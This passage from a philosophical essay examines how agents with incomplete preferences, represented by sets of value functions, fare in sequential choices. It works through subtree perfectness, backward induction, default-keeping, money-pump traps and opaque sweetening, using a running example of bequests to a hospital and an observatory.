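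This is close to what the philosopher Edward McClennen called "separability". Huntley and Troffaes show that his condition is equivalent to theirs, provided the agent doesn't revise her plans along the way.

Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, give an example with two utility functions that carries over directly to value sets. At the first choice, the agent can take an option that scores (2, 2) or move on to a second choice between (3, −3) and (1, 1). Taking (1, 1) is unacceptable in the whole problem, because both functions prefer (2, 2), but it is acceptable when the second choice is considered alone, because the second function prefers it to (3, −3). An agent could therefore move on intending to take (3, −3), then take (1, 1), and end up with an outcome that both functions rank below the one she turned down.

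This agent goes wrong only if she mispredicts her own behaviour. If she had known that she would take (1, 1), she would have seen that taking (2, 2) at the start was better according to every function. The case of the two buildings is therefore harder, because she can go wrong there even if she predicts her own behaviour perfectly.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that a rule that allows gaps can't be subtree perfect. They show that subtree perfection requires, among other things, that when a menu shrinks but keeps at least one acceptable option, the acceptable options on the smaller menu are exactly the remaining ones that were acceptable before. They also show that a rule meets this condition for all menus only if it always chooses the top options in a complete and transitive ranking.

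Gaps can violate the condition. Suppose there is a gap between X and Y that remains when X is sweetened. On a menu of X, sweetened X and Y, the acceptable options are sweetened X and Y. If sweetened X is removed, the condition requires Y to be the only acceptable option, but X is acceptable too, because nothing left on the menu dominates it. Ties satisfy the condition, because any sweetening breaks a tie.

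Another advantage of a subtree-perfect rule is that it permits exactly the same plans whether the agent chooses a complete plan at the start or decides each step as it comes, considering only what she can still reach. Conversely, if a step-by-step rule of this kind permits exactly the same plans as a planning rule, then the planning rule is subtree perfect.

The result applies to rules that are subtree perfect in *every* tree, and subtree perfection in one tree isn't enough. In the coin-toss version of the buildings, both answers to each act belong to some maximal plan, so the solution of each part matches the solution of the whole. Yet an agent who decides only after the toss may still follow the dominated policy of always refusing. Huntley and Troffaes (2012) give a similar warning. Their agent faces one of two choices with equal probability, and each choice has two options. Every option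 is acceptable where it comes up, but only two of the four plans are optimal under at least one probability in her set.

Huntley and Troffaes mention that an agent whose rule isn't subtree perfect may have to take account of options she refused in the past and events that never happened. If an unexpected option turns up halfway through, she may have to reconsider the whole problem instead of only what is left of it. They say one should "think carefully" before giving up subtree perfectness.

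### Giving up completeness or giving up independence

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) had already connected consistent behaviour in decision trees with a complete ranking. He assumed that an agent must behave consistently in every finite tree, acting in each part as she would if that part were the whole problem. He also assumed *consequentialism*, on which only consequences matter, so two trees offering the same possible consequences must lead to the same acceptable ones. From these assumptions he derived a complete and transitive ranking and the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two gambles doesn't change when the agent mixes both with the same third gamble in the same proportions.

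The woman with the buildings has to give up one of Hammond's two assumptions. If she chose from a single list of all four plans, doing neither act would be unacceptable, because doing both dominates it. Under free picking, doing neither becomes acceptable when the same four results come from two successive choices, which violates consequentialism. If she instead follows a maximal plan, she treats Act B differently after refusing Act A than she would if Act B were her only decision, which violates consistency between the part and the whole. She could keep both assumptions only by filling every gap in her ranking of the options.

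One can reasonably reply that this is an argument against Hammond's assumptions. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises his case for them, but also offers a related argument, based on sure losses over time, that is meant to achieve his aims better.

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, asked what difference it makes whether a theory gives up independence or ordering, the requirement of a complete ranking. *Editors note*, a summary by the journal's editors, reports that he argued for giving up ordering because giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices. An agent with a value set gives up ordering, as he recommends, but keeps independence. Every function scores gambles by their averages, so mixing the same third gamble into two options never changes a shared verdict between them.

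The argument is contested. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, describes it as assuming that a plan stays acceptable when one replaces something at a later choice with something the agent regards as equally good. A critic of independence could object that this begs the question, and Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the assumption to answer that objection.

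Even if Seidenfeld is right, his approach doesn't prevent the double refusal. As Huntley and Troffaes describe his method, the agent works backwards, and wherever she would find several options acceptable, she treats her later choice as a chance event she knows nothing about. In the buildings case, doing Act A then leads to either (15, −10) or (5, 5), and refusing it leads to either (0, 0) or (−10, 15). Since (15, −10) doesn't beat (0, 0) on every function, she may refuse Act A, and she may then refuse Act B as well. Her choices are coherent given how little she can predict about herself, but every function still ranks the result, (0, 0), below the swap, (5, 5).

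### Backward induction that keeps more than one plan

Ordinary backward induction replaces each later choice with one predicted result. An agent with preference gaps can instead keep every maximal continuation and discard only the dominated ones. She then moves back a step, combines the remaining continuations into longer plans, discards any plans that are now dominated, and repeats this until she reaches the start.

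In the buildings example, she eliminates no options at the last step. She keeps both (5, 5) and (15, −10) after Act A, and both (0, 0) and (−10, 15) after a refusal. At the first step, she compares all four and eliminates (0, 0) because (5, 5) is better. The three that remain are exactly the maximal plans.

In *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction always finds the right plans for an agent with a set of probabilities, whether she accepts all maximal plans or only those that are optimal under some probability in the set. They were surprised that an agent can therefore use backward induction even when her choices lack subtree perfectness.

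In their worked example, a walker decides whether to take a waterproof and whether to buy a newspaper for the forecast. She has six possible plans. With precise probabilities, she should buy the paper if it costs less than 1.2 units of utility. They then suppose that she trusts those probabilities only 90%, and the remaining 10% could be any distribution. Now she should buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58 and shouldn't if it costs more than 1.58. In between, buying and not buying are both maximal. Working backwards gives the same answer as comparing all six plans at once.

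The theorem rests on four conditions. Put a little loosely, they are:

1. If two options give the same result in every case that is still possible, then both are acceptable or neither is.
2. Removing unacceptable options from a menu doesn't change which of the others are acceptable.
3. An option that is unacceptable on a small menu stays unacceptable on any larger menu that contains it.
4. An unacceptable continuation stays unacceptable when it becomes one branch of a chance event whose other branches stay the same.

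A rule works in every finite tree if and only if it meets all four conditions. The first, third and fourth alone guarantee that every part of an acceptable plan is acceptable.

Maximality meets these conditions for sets of value functions, given the assumptions made so far. The first holds because every function gives equal scores to options with the same results. Huntley and Troffaes prove the second and third for any strict partial order, meaning any "better than" relation that is transitive and never ranks an option above itself. Shared verdicts form such a relation. The fourth follows from the proof about parts of a plan, because a continuation that beats another on every function still does so after its advantage on each function shrinks to, say, 30% of its original size.

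The four conditions also hold for an agent who accepts exactly those plans that are acceptable under at least one of her value functions. Each function on its own meets the conditions, and Huntley and Troffaes show that they still hold when functions are combined in this way.

These results assume that the agent's choices don't affect the probabilities of chance events. They also require every chance branch to have positive probability, as does *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022). For idealized values, the more worrying assumption is that each function scores a gamble by its average result. Suppose one of the woman's later selves would care about giving both towns a fair chance of getting a hospital. She might slightly prefer to build it in the first town if nothing else were at stake, but prefer the second town for one outcome of a coin toss if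 the other outcome already favours the first. That violates the fourth condition, so working backwards could discard a continuation that belongs in the best plan.

Huntley and Troffaes find that the fourth condition usually causes the most difficulty. It fails for *interval dominance*, a rule that rejects an option only if its highest expected score across the set is below the lowest expected score of some alternative. In their counterexample, one continuation always scores 1 and another scores between 2 and 3, so the rule rejects the first. They then make each continuation one side of an even gamble whose other side scores between 1 and 3. The two gambles score between 1 and 2 and between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule no longer rejects either one. (With value functions, the rule would also need the common unit that they lack.)

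Worst-case choice, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected score, fails the same condition more seriously. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes (2012), the first of two plans has the higher minimum at the start (0.5 against −0.2), but the second has the higher minimum once the agent reaches the choice on which the plans differ (0 against −0.4). An agent who works backwards can therefore end up with a plan that is worse, by her own standard, than another she could have adopted.

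Maximality avoids this reversal, but the woman may still fail to follow a maximal plan. The procedure eliminates the double refusal only at the first step, when all four plans are still open to her. If she refuses Act A and then considers Act B afresh, refusing it is maximal again. To avoid refusing both, she has to remember that the procedure ruled that plan out. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that only the agent's resolve keeps her to her plan, and that this kind of solution might be acceptable only where she can't change her mind, for example because she has given other people instructions in advance.

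## Does it help to keep the default whenever the value functions disagree?

An agent who follows a plan has to remember which other plans she ruled out. If she keeps the default instead, she only has to compare what she has with the current offer, and switch if every value function ranks the offer higher.

People often stick with what they have, a habit economists call "status quo maintenance". Behavioural economists usually explain it by assuming that a person's preferences change with her possessions. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects that nobody can then judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. He suggests that her preferences may stay the same but be incomplete. On this account, the habit is consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason for it to die out.

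How well the habit serves her depends on which swaps come up, and in what order.

### Swaps that lead back to something worse

Suppose the woman has pledged her bequest to the hospital, which scores (10, 0). She can switch the pledge to the observatory, which scores (0, 10). She could then switch back, but the legal fees would lower the hospital bequest's scores to (9, −1). She knows all this from the start.

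Free picking lets her make both switches, because the functions disagree about the hospital and the observatory, and about the observatory and the soured hospital. She can end up with (9, −1) when she could have kept (10, 0) by doing nothing. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, credits this case to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

The switching can also continue. From the soured hospital she may switch to a soured observatory at (−1, 9), then to a hospital at (8, −2), and so on. Each round trip lowers both scores by one point, but the functions never share a verdict against the next switch. After a hundred round trips her scores would be (−90, −100).

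Default-keeping stops her at the first switch. More generally, as long as doing nothing leaves her position unchanged, nothing she has held or directly refused can dominate her final position. When she refuses an offer, at least one function ranks it no higher than what she has. Every later move raises her score on that function, so that function will never rank the refused offer above her final position.

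Mu (2019), in *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences*, studies a procedure of this kind. A decision-maker goes through a list, compares each candidate with her current choice, and keeps the current choice if the two are incomparable. By the argument above, she always finishes with a maximal option, though which one depends on the order of the list. Suppose the list is the hospital, the observatory, and a sweetened hospital at (11, 1), in that order. She keeps the hospital over the observatory, then switches to the sweetened hospital. If the observatory comes first, she keeps it throughout.

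### Swaps that lead back to something better

The guarantee doesn't cover an option that she can reach only through another one. Suppose there are no legal fees, and a donor has promised to enlarge the hospital if someone moves a pledge to it from the observatory. Switching to the observatory and back would give her the enlarged hospital at (11, 1), which every function ranks above her current hospital at (10, 0). But she stays with her current hospital, because default-keeping rules out the first switch, which would lower the first function's value from 10 to 0.

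Backward induction doesn't help. If she made the first switch, she would hold the observatory and have an offer of the sweetened hospital. Accepting would lower the second function's value from 10 to 1, so she would refuse. She can therefore predict that the first switch would get her only the observatory, and there is no shared verdict in favour of that. She would accept the whole package if a clerk carried out the second switch automatically, so the obstacle is that she expects to refuse the second switch herself.

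Free picking is a little better here. She may still keep the ordinary hospital, but she may also switch and end up with the observatory or the sweetened hospital, neither of which is dominated.

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) is the best-known defence of default-keeping among people who work on AI safety. Wentworth compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee that must agree unanimously to any change, and wrote that such a committee can't be exploited and doesn't throw away resources. He was right that nobody can get it to pay for what it already has, but four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he withdrew the claim that it avoids dominated strategies.

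In his new example, David and John choose a pizza together. David scores mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. John scores mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

To simplify, suppose David and John are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, David averages 2 and John averages 1.5. If both gave up their vetoes, David would average 2.5 and John 2. As in the coin-toss version of the two buildings, neither offer on its own leaves them with a dominated pizza, but their policy of keeping the vetoes is dominated.

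Wentworth's remedy is a contract under which each of them gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, and the only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

### Small forgone gains add up

In the case of the laboratory and the clinic, the woman also refuses both acts if she keeps the default, because the functions disagree about each. Foresight doesn't change this, since she would still refuse Act B after doing Act A and so can't count on reaching the swap at (5, 5). Default-keeping therefore guarantees that she refuses both acts, which free picking only allows.

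The loss is modest for one pair of buildings. But suppose she runs a large trust that faces 1,000 such pairs, and that their scores add up. She refuses 2,000 acts and finishes at (0, 0) when she could have had (5000, 5000), a loss of 5,000 points on every function in her value set. She could not have noticed this loss at any single refusal.

The default-keeper would have done better by accepting or refusing each act on the toss of a fair coin. Tossing a coin yields an average of (2.5, 2.5) per pair, or (2500, 2500) over the thousand pairs. That is only half of what was available, but it would almost certainly have put her far ahead of where she finished on both functions.

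Tossing a coin is not always better than keeping the default. In the second version of Levi's example, the two acts score (45, −55) and (−55, 45), so doing both loses 10 points on each function. Over 1,000 such pairs, the coin-tosser expects to lose 5,000 points on each function, while the default-keeper loses nothing. Keeping the default does well where changes tend to combine badly, as they do here, but poorly where they tend to combine well.

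Her results also depend heavily on where she starts. Suppose an earlier trustee had already done both acts, and she must decide whether to undo either. Undoing Act A would take her from (5, 5) to (−10, 15), and undoing Act B would take her to (15, −10). The functions disagree about both changes, so she leaves the buildings as they are, even though the same rule would never have led her to make the swap herself. She would also change nothing if only one of the acts had been done.

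This is awkward for someone who adopted the rule to avoid arbitrariness. The woman didn't want where the money goes to depend on an arbitrary choice between her later selves, but if she keeps the default, whoever put the buildings there decides instead.

### Traps that permit a loss and traps that force one

*Money-Pump Arguments* calls a trap *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. A trap is *non-forcing* if going along is never irrational but there is at least one step at which she could decline without being irrational. (The wording is careful because the book holds that, in a gap, choosing either option is neither rationally permitted nor irrational.)

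In the case with the legal fees, a free picker can lose money but isn't forced to. She might switch to the observatory and stay there, in which case the trader has only made an exchange and may be worse off himself, so this is a poor way to extract money from her. But in the case with the generous donor, a default-keeper cannot avoid the bad outcome as long as she follows her rule, although nobody takes anything from her.

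A free picker might try to protect herself by being careful about which choices she lets herself reach, and the book argues that she has to be. Suppose she knows the whole set-up, gives up the hospital and ends with the soured hospital. That series of choices is irrational, so at least one choice in it must be. It can't be the last one, because by then the unsoured hospital is out of reach and the functions disagree about what is left. So the mistake was giving up the hospital. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does later, giving it up was a mistake even if she then picks the observatory.

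The result is a *precaution principle*. If the agent can either take X now or move on to a choice between a worse version of X and some Y that isn't better than that version, she should take X.

The book also gives a broader version, with what it calls a slightly less conclusive argument. She should reject an option if it might lead to something worse than the alternative might lead to, while the alternative carries no such risk in return. ("Might" here covers any later choice that wouldn't be irrational.)

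The broader version does surprisingly well in the cases so far. In the generous donor case, keeping the hospital leaves her with (10, 0), which is worse than the (11, 1) she might get by switching. Nothing she might get by switching is worse than (10, 0) on every function, so she switches. In the two buildings case, refusing Act A might leave her with (0, 0), which is worse than the (5, 5) she might get by doing it. No possible result of doing Act A is worse on every function than any possible result of refusing it, so she does Act A and can't end up refusing both acts. The order of the acts affects what she does, since she would have had to accept Act B if it had come first, but she avoids the dominated plan.

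### A trap for cautious agents

Caution doesn't help with the book's *Dual-Souring Money Pump*, which it traces to Hammond. Suppose the woman must choose between two lawyers. One can arrange the hospital or a soured observatory, and the other can arrange the observatory or a soured hospital. Whichever lawyer she chooses, she may pick the soured option, even though the other lawyer could have arranged the unsoured version. Neither lawyer is the safer choice, so she can't use the precaution principle to choose between them. The trap is still non-forcing, because she may also pick the unsoured option.

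Adding defaults to this case can make the outcome worse. Suppose each lawyer will arrange the soured option unless she asks for the other one. A default-keeper never asks, because at either office the functions disagree about the change. She ends up with either (9, −1) or (−1, 9), when she could have had one more point on each function. Her earlier guarantee fails because keeping the default no longer leaves her where she began.

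The *Precaution Money Pump* is meant to force a loss on an agent who is cautious enough to avoid one in the single-souring case. She starts with the hospital at (10, 0) and knows that up to four offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the series.

1. A soured hospital, (9, −1).
2. A hospital soured twice, (8, −2).
3. The observatory, (0, 10).
4. A soured observatory, (−1, 9).

If she refuses all four, she keeps the hospital. She reasons backwards:

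- At the fourth offer, the functions disagree about the soured observatory and the hospital, so she might choose either.
- At the third, she can have the observatory now or risk ending up with the soured one. The hospital, the only other thing she could get by waiting, isn't better than the soured observatory. The precaution principle tells her to take the observatory.
- At the second, she is therefore choosing between the twice-soured hospital and the observatory. The functions disagree, so she might choose either.
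- At the first, she can have the soured hospital now or risk ending up with the twice-soured one. The observatory isn't better than the twice-soured hospital, so the precaution principle tells her to accept.

She loses a point on each function by swapping the hospital for a worse one, though she could have kept the original by saying no four times. According to the book, if her gaps also remain when the options differ slightly in money, a longer version of the series can lead her to pay a large sum at the start just to make the trader go away.

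To reach its conclusion that rational agents have no gaps, the book assumes that:

- She reasons by backward induction, at least at choices she can reach without having made a mistake.
- A rational agent doesn't knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would make an otherwise rational agent break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.
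- The series of four offers is possible.
- A gap survives some souring of at least one option, and if it survives souring on one side, it survives some souring on the other.
- Separability holds.
- Giving up an option and then choosing a soured version of it, while knowing the set-up, is an irrational series of choices.
- An irrational series contains at least one irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were already irrational.
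- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she in fact does later.

Anyone who accepts the precaution principle outright can drop the last three assumptions. The assumption about souring is easy to grant here, since the gap between the hospital and the observatory remains after any souring of less than 10 points on either side. Yan also accepts the assumption that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, but he denies that the series is irrational.

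The precaution principle itself is harder to accept for an agent who acts only on shared verdicts. At the third offer, suppose she thinks there is a probability p that she would go on to choose the soured observatory, and would otherwise keep the hospital. Refusing the observatory is then worth

(10 − 11p, 9p)

compared with (0, 10) for taking it. The second function always favours taking the observatory, but the first favours refusing it unless p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If she expects to settle the last choice by tossing a coin, refusing is worth (4.5, 4.5), and the functions plainly disagree. The principle tells her to take the observatory anyway, even if the chance of a bad pick is tiny. That would make sense if the hospital and the observatory were tied, because then any small risk would break the tie. It makes much less sense when they aren't tied and one function thinks the hospital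 is 10 points better.

The book's answer is that its argument for precaution doesn't use her probabilities, so it applies even if she is certain what she will pick. Default-keeping raises doubts about this answer. A default-keeper refuses all four offers and ends up with the hospital she started with. She can do this with full foresight, because she knows at the third offer that she would refuse the fourth. The precaution principle still implies that she made a mistake by refusing the observatory, even though her rule never exposed her to the bad outcome that precaution is supposed to prevent.

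The book considers an agent like this, who is certain that she will follow a fixed rule for breaking gaps. It replies that the argument fails for her only if abandoning the rule at the last choice would be irrational, which separability excludes. So the argument applies only to agents with gaps who accept separability and conclude from it that they can't rely on their own rule.

Each way of handling gaps fares differently in these cases:

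| Case | Free picking | Default-keeping | Broad precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal fees (single souring) | May end with the soured hospital | Keeps the hospital | Keeps the hospital |
| Generous donor (single sweetening) | May miss the sweetened hospital | Always misses it | Ends with the observatory or the sweetened hospital |
| Act A, then Act B | May refuse both | Always refuses both | Does Act A, then may do or refuse Act B |
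| Two lawyers (dual souring) | May end with a soured option | Always does if that is each lawyer's default | May end with a soured option |
| Four offers | May end with the soured observatory | Keeps the hospital | Always ends with the soured hospital |

Thornley argues that a trap that catches agents who handle gaps one way may not catch those who handle them another way, so the gaps themselves aren't the problem. He also points out that keeping the default works in the souring case but fails in the sweetening case. He proposes instead that the agent should never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, replies that an option she can no longer have shouldn't affect her choice.

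## Can a shared verdict disappear when the agent learns more?

In the swaps between the hospital and the observatory, the woman knew what each offer would bring her. When outcomes depend on chance, she can also run into trouble because a shared verdict may disappear once she learns some fact. She may even know beforehand that it will disappear whatever she learns.

In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) considers an agent who has no preference between two items, even when either is slightly improved. Bales, Cohen and Handfield quote his main example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A coin toss decides which item goes into which of two opaque boxes, and the agent then sees a dollar go into the right-hand box. He may obviously take that box, but the puzzle, which philosophers call *opaque sweetening*, is whether he must.

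Suppose the woman has to choose between two schemes in which a fair coin toss determines which project her bequest funds. The plain scheme funds the hospital, (10, 0), on heads and the observatory, (0, 10), on tails. The sweetened scheme swaps the projects, and a donor adds a little to whichever one is funded. It funds a sweetened observatory, (1, 11), on heads and a sweetened hospital, (11, 1), on tails.

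The plain scheme has an expected score of 5 and the sweetened scheme has 6 under both value functions and every weighted average of them. The shared verdict is therefore that the sweetened scheme is better.

If the coin lands heads, she compares (10, 0) with (1, 11), and if it lands tails, she compares (0, 10) with (11, 1). Both comparisons are gaps. She can also lose the verdict without seeing the coin. If the probability of heads is h, the sweetened scheme's lead is 11 − 20h on the first function and 20h − 9 on the second. Both are positive only if h is between 45% and 55%, so a tip that heads is 60% likely would create a gap.

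### Swapping once the coin has landed

Hare's agent chooses only once. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a case where someone adds $50 to one of two holidays on Monday and picks a holiday on Tuesday. He finds it unclear whether Hare's approach bears on this puzzle, partly because chance determines where the sweetener goes in Hare's example. Neither of them discusses adding a later choice to Hare's own case.

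Suppose the woman chooses the sweetened scheme. Once the coin has landed, she may swap her project for the one that the plain scheme would have funded. She has four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | (1, 11) | (11, 1) | (6, 6) |
| Swap on heads only | (10, 0) | (11, 1) | (10.5, 0.5) |
| Swap on tails only | (1, 11) | (0, 10) | (0.5, 10.5) |
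| Always swap | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (5, 5) |

Free picking allows the agent to swap after either result. If she would swap after both, her plan is the same as the plain scheme, which every value function ranked as worse than the alternative at the start.

The objection to her choices is less serious than in the case with the legal fees. Bradley's holidaymaker can end up with a scuba trip and no money when he could have had the same trip and $50, but the woman never ends up with a project that every function ranks below the one she gave up. As in the coin-toss version of the two buildings, only her policy is dominated. But here she has already made one choice because of a shared verdict, and her later choices undo it.

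How much would it be worth to rule out the swaps before the toss? If she is certain to swap on both results, ruling them out raises her expected scores from (5, 5) to (6, 6), so it is worth up to one point on every function. If she would settle each swap by tossing a coin of her own, it is worth half a point. More generally, suppose she would swap with probability p after heads and q after tails. Ruling out the swaps is then worth

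5.5q − 4.5p on the first function, and

5.5p − 4.5q on the second.

Both amounts are positive only if p and q are close. With p at 50% and q at 70%, ruling out the swaps gains 1.6 points on the first function and loses 0.4 on the second. A free picker who can't predict her own whims may therefore have no shared verdict in favour of paying, even though she sees the danger.

An agent guided by the first function alone wouldn't pay anything. She would keep the swaps available, use the one after heads, and expect 10.5 instead of 6. The fee is worth paying only because a free picker might use the swaps badly, and she could avoid that without paying by declining both swaps.

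She could also protect herself by not looking at the coin. If she had to accept or refuse the swap without knowing how the coin had landed, she would compare the two schemes as wholes, and every function would favor refusing. A free picker who expects to swap on both results would therefore do better, on every function, to give up half a point to avoid learning the result. An agent with a single value function has no such reason to avoid free information, since she would use it only to make swaps that she expects to be improvements.

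Default-keeping gives the woman (6, 6) without any fee, because neither swap has a shared verdict in its favour. But this depends on which scheme she holds when the coin lands. If she holds the plain scheme and someone offers her the sweetened one a minute before the toss, she accepts. If the offer comes a minute later than the toss, she refuses it whichever way the coin has landed, and her policy is worth only (5, 5).

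### Was the sweetened scheme better in the first place?

She could avoid the charge of inconsistency by denying that the sweetened scheme was ever better. Some philosophers defend this view for reasons unrelated to sequences.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues against the shared-verdict rule for gambles, which says that an agent ought to choose whatever has the higher expected value on every function in the set. In her example, a donor can't rank a meals programme against an arts programme. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but he has forgotten which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Every value function gives driving east the higher expected value, but Schoenfield thinks the donor is permitted to drive either way.

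Her reason is that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. The donor is certain that driving east won't produce a better outcome than driving west, because a lift for the traveller isn't enough to settle the comparison between the programmes. She says a theory that still requires him to go east has an "expected-value fetish". Bales and colleagues defend a similar principle they call *Competitiveness*, under which an agent may choose an option if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative.

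On this view, the woman may choose the plain scheme at the start, so ending up with it isn't a failure. But judging state by state doesn't excuse her refusal of both Act A and Act B, a choice that involves no chance.

Whether Schoenfield's argument applies to idealized values depends on what the value set represents. Compared with the plain scheme, the sweetened scheme has an even chance of gaining 11 points or losing 9 on the first function. On the equally weighted average, it gains one point whichever way the coin lands. So no function in the set implies that the sweetened scheme is certain to bring no improvement. That claim is true only if "improvement" means improvement on every function at once.

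Schoenfield can accept this, because she assumes that some goods really are on a par and uses the set of functions only to represent that fact. If rival idealizations are equally good and none is correct, the woman is in a similar position. But if one of them is correct and she doesn't know which, she can be sure that the correct one gives the sweetened scheme the higher expected score, which makes Schoenfield's objection much weaker.

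On the other side, Hare argues that only an option's *prospects* matter, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose the agent can take a single opaque box, containing one of the two items, with or without a dollar. He should take the dollar. In the two-box case, taking the right-hand box offers the same prospects as taking the single box with the dollar, so he should take the right-hand box.

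Bales and colleagues reply that the dollar is worth taking in the one-box case whatever the odds, while the argument about two boxes works only if the odds are even. If a die puts one item in the right-hand box five times out of six, Hare's theory allows the agent to take either box. They see this as a mismatch between the theory and the intuition behind it. The mismatch seems less damaging because, with uneven odds, choosing a box also changes the agent's chance of getting each item, so the difference in how much he values them matters. With even odds, both boxes give him the same chance of each item, so that difference cancels out.

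Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, argues for Hare's side with a harder case, which bears directly on the fee for ruling out swaps. Suppose the woman can pay 0.1 points to be sure of the sweetened scheme's project. Otherwise she rolls a die, gets the plain scheme's project on a one, and keeps the sweetened project on any other number. Paying is worth 5.9 on every function and rolling is worth about 5.83, so the shared verdict is to pay. Yet whatever number comes up, the functions won't all rank what she gets by rolling below what she would have got by paying, and five times in six she gets the same project without the fee. Doody thinks she must at least be allowed to roll.

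A free picker who would swap one time in six faces the same choice. If Doody is right, the picker may decline to pay the fee even though paying it is better according to every value function.

### An argument for judging by prospects

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the sweetened option in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Under their principle of *stochastic dominance*, a gamble is better if it gives the same chances of better outcomes.

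They first reject the idea that an agent may always adopt the attitudes she would have with full information. Suppose one gamble adds sugar to her drink if a coin lands heads, and another adds it if the coin lands tails. She knows she won't be indifferent between them once she sees the coin, but she should clearly be indifferent now. Anyone who thinks she may defer to her better-informed self must therefore explain why she should defer to a future *lack of preference* but not to a future lack of indifference.

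They also reject the claim that caring about final outcomes supports judging state by state. Suppose a coin decides whether someone becomes a lawyer or a poet, and a second gamble swaps which side of the coin leads to which career and adds a dollar to either salary. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Across the two results, the gambles are exactly equal in fulfilment, and the second is better in money. On their view, an agent who ignores this cares too much about overall rankings and too little about what makes the outcomes good.

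Their positive argument has three assumptions. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, is that an agent comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which they have the same result. The third is that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, she doesn't mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails. For example, she doesn't mind whether heads funds the hospital and tails burns the money, or the reverse.

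Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital | Observatory | Money burned |
| 2 | Money burned | Observatory | Hospital |
| 3 | Observatory | Money burned | Hospital |
| 4 | Observatory | Hospital | Money burned |

Gambles 1 and 2 have the same outcome in state 2. They differ only in which of the other states leads to funding the hospital and which leads to burning the money, so she is indifferent between them. Gamble 3 is gamble 2 with the observatory and burning the money swapped, and gamble 4 is gamble 3 with the hospital and burning the money swapped. She is indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.

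Both gambles burn the money in state 3, so she can ignore that state. In the remaining states, each gamble gives an even chance of the hospital or the observatory, but the two gambles pair the projects with opposite sides of the coin. She therefore doesn't mind which project goes with heads, even though she has a gap between the projects.

She is therefore indifferent between the plain scheme and its reverse, which funds the observatory on heads and the hospital on tails. The sweetened scheme is better than the reverse whether the coin lands heads or tails, so she must prefer the sweetened scheme to the plain one.

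A critic could reject the third assumption as too close to the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson reply that it covers only outcomes without a gap between them, where reasoning by probabilities isn't in dispute. An agent who scores gambles by their averages on each function already satisfies all three assumptions, so their argument is a good defence of the verdict she reached before the toss. It doesn't cover her choice afterwards, when she is comparing two certain outcomes. If anything, it makes her later swaps harder to excuse, because she can no longer say the plain scheme was just as acceptable.

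### When no prize is better

Someone can accept all this and still doubt other shared verdicts about gambles. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and can't always rank trades between them. A coin toss will either give her four matchsticks and take two marbles, or give her four marbles and take two matchsticks. Written as changes in her matchsticks and marbles, in that order, the prizes are (4, −2) and (−2, 4). She has a gap between each prize and keeping what she has, (0, 0), but on average the game gives her one more of each.

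Lederman finds it natural to think that Mira should not prefer to play. He proposes *Negative Dominance*, on which an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer at least one prize of the first to at least one prize of the second. Mira prefers neither prize to what she has, so the principle implies that she should not prefer to play.

But there is a strong argument that she should play:

1. Mira values each item steadily and is neutral about risk, so she is indifferent between what she has and a fair gamble on matchsticks alone or marbles alone.
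2. By the independence axiom, she is also indifferent between what she has and a die roll with four equally likely results: (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Improve the die roll by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She now prefers it to what she has.
4. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks and average (−2, 4). The results (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in marbles and average (4, −2). So the improved die roll is worth the same to her as the original coin toss.

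Unlike in Hare's case, reversing heads and tails doesn't help here, because neither of Mira's prizes beats what she has. So she could accept the sweetened scheme and still refuse the coin toss. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Lederman's more formal paper, proves that a fairly strong theory can satisfy both stochastic dominance and Negative Dominance if it drops independence.

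An agent who acts on shared verdicts about average scores has to play Mira's game. The coin-toss version of the two buildings, where always accepting beat always refusing, has the same structure. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance would deny that always refusing is dominated there. They would still have to condemn refusing both Act A and Act B when the agent faces the two in turn and, if they accept stochastic dominance, always swapping in the sweetened scheme. Giving up independence would also remove the basis for the earlier proof that working backwards finds every maximal plan.

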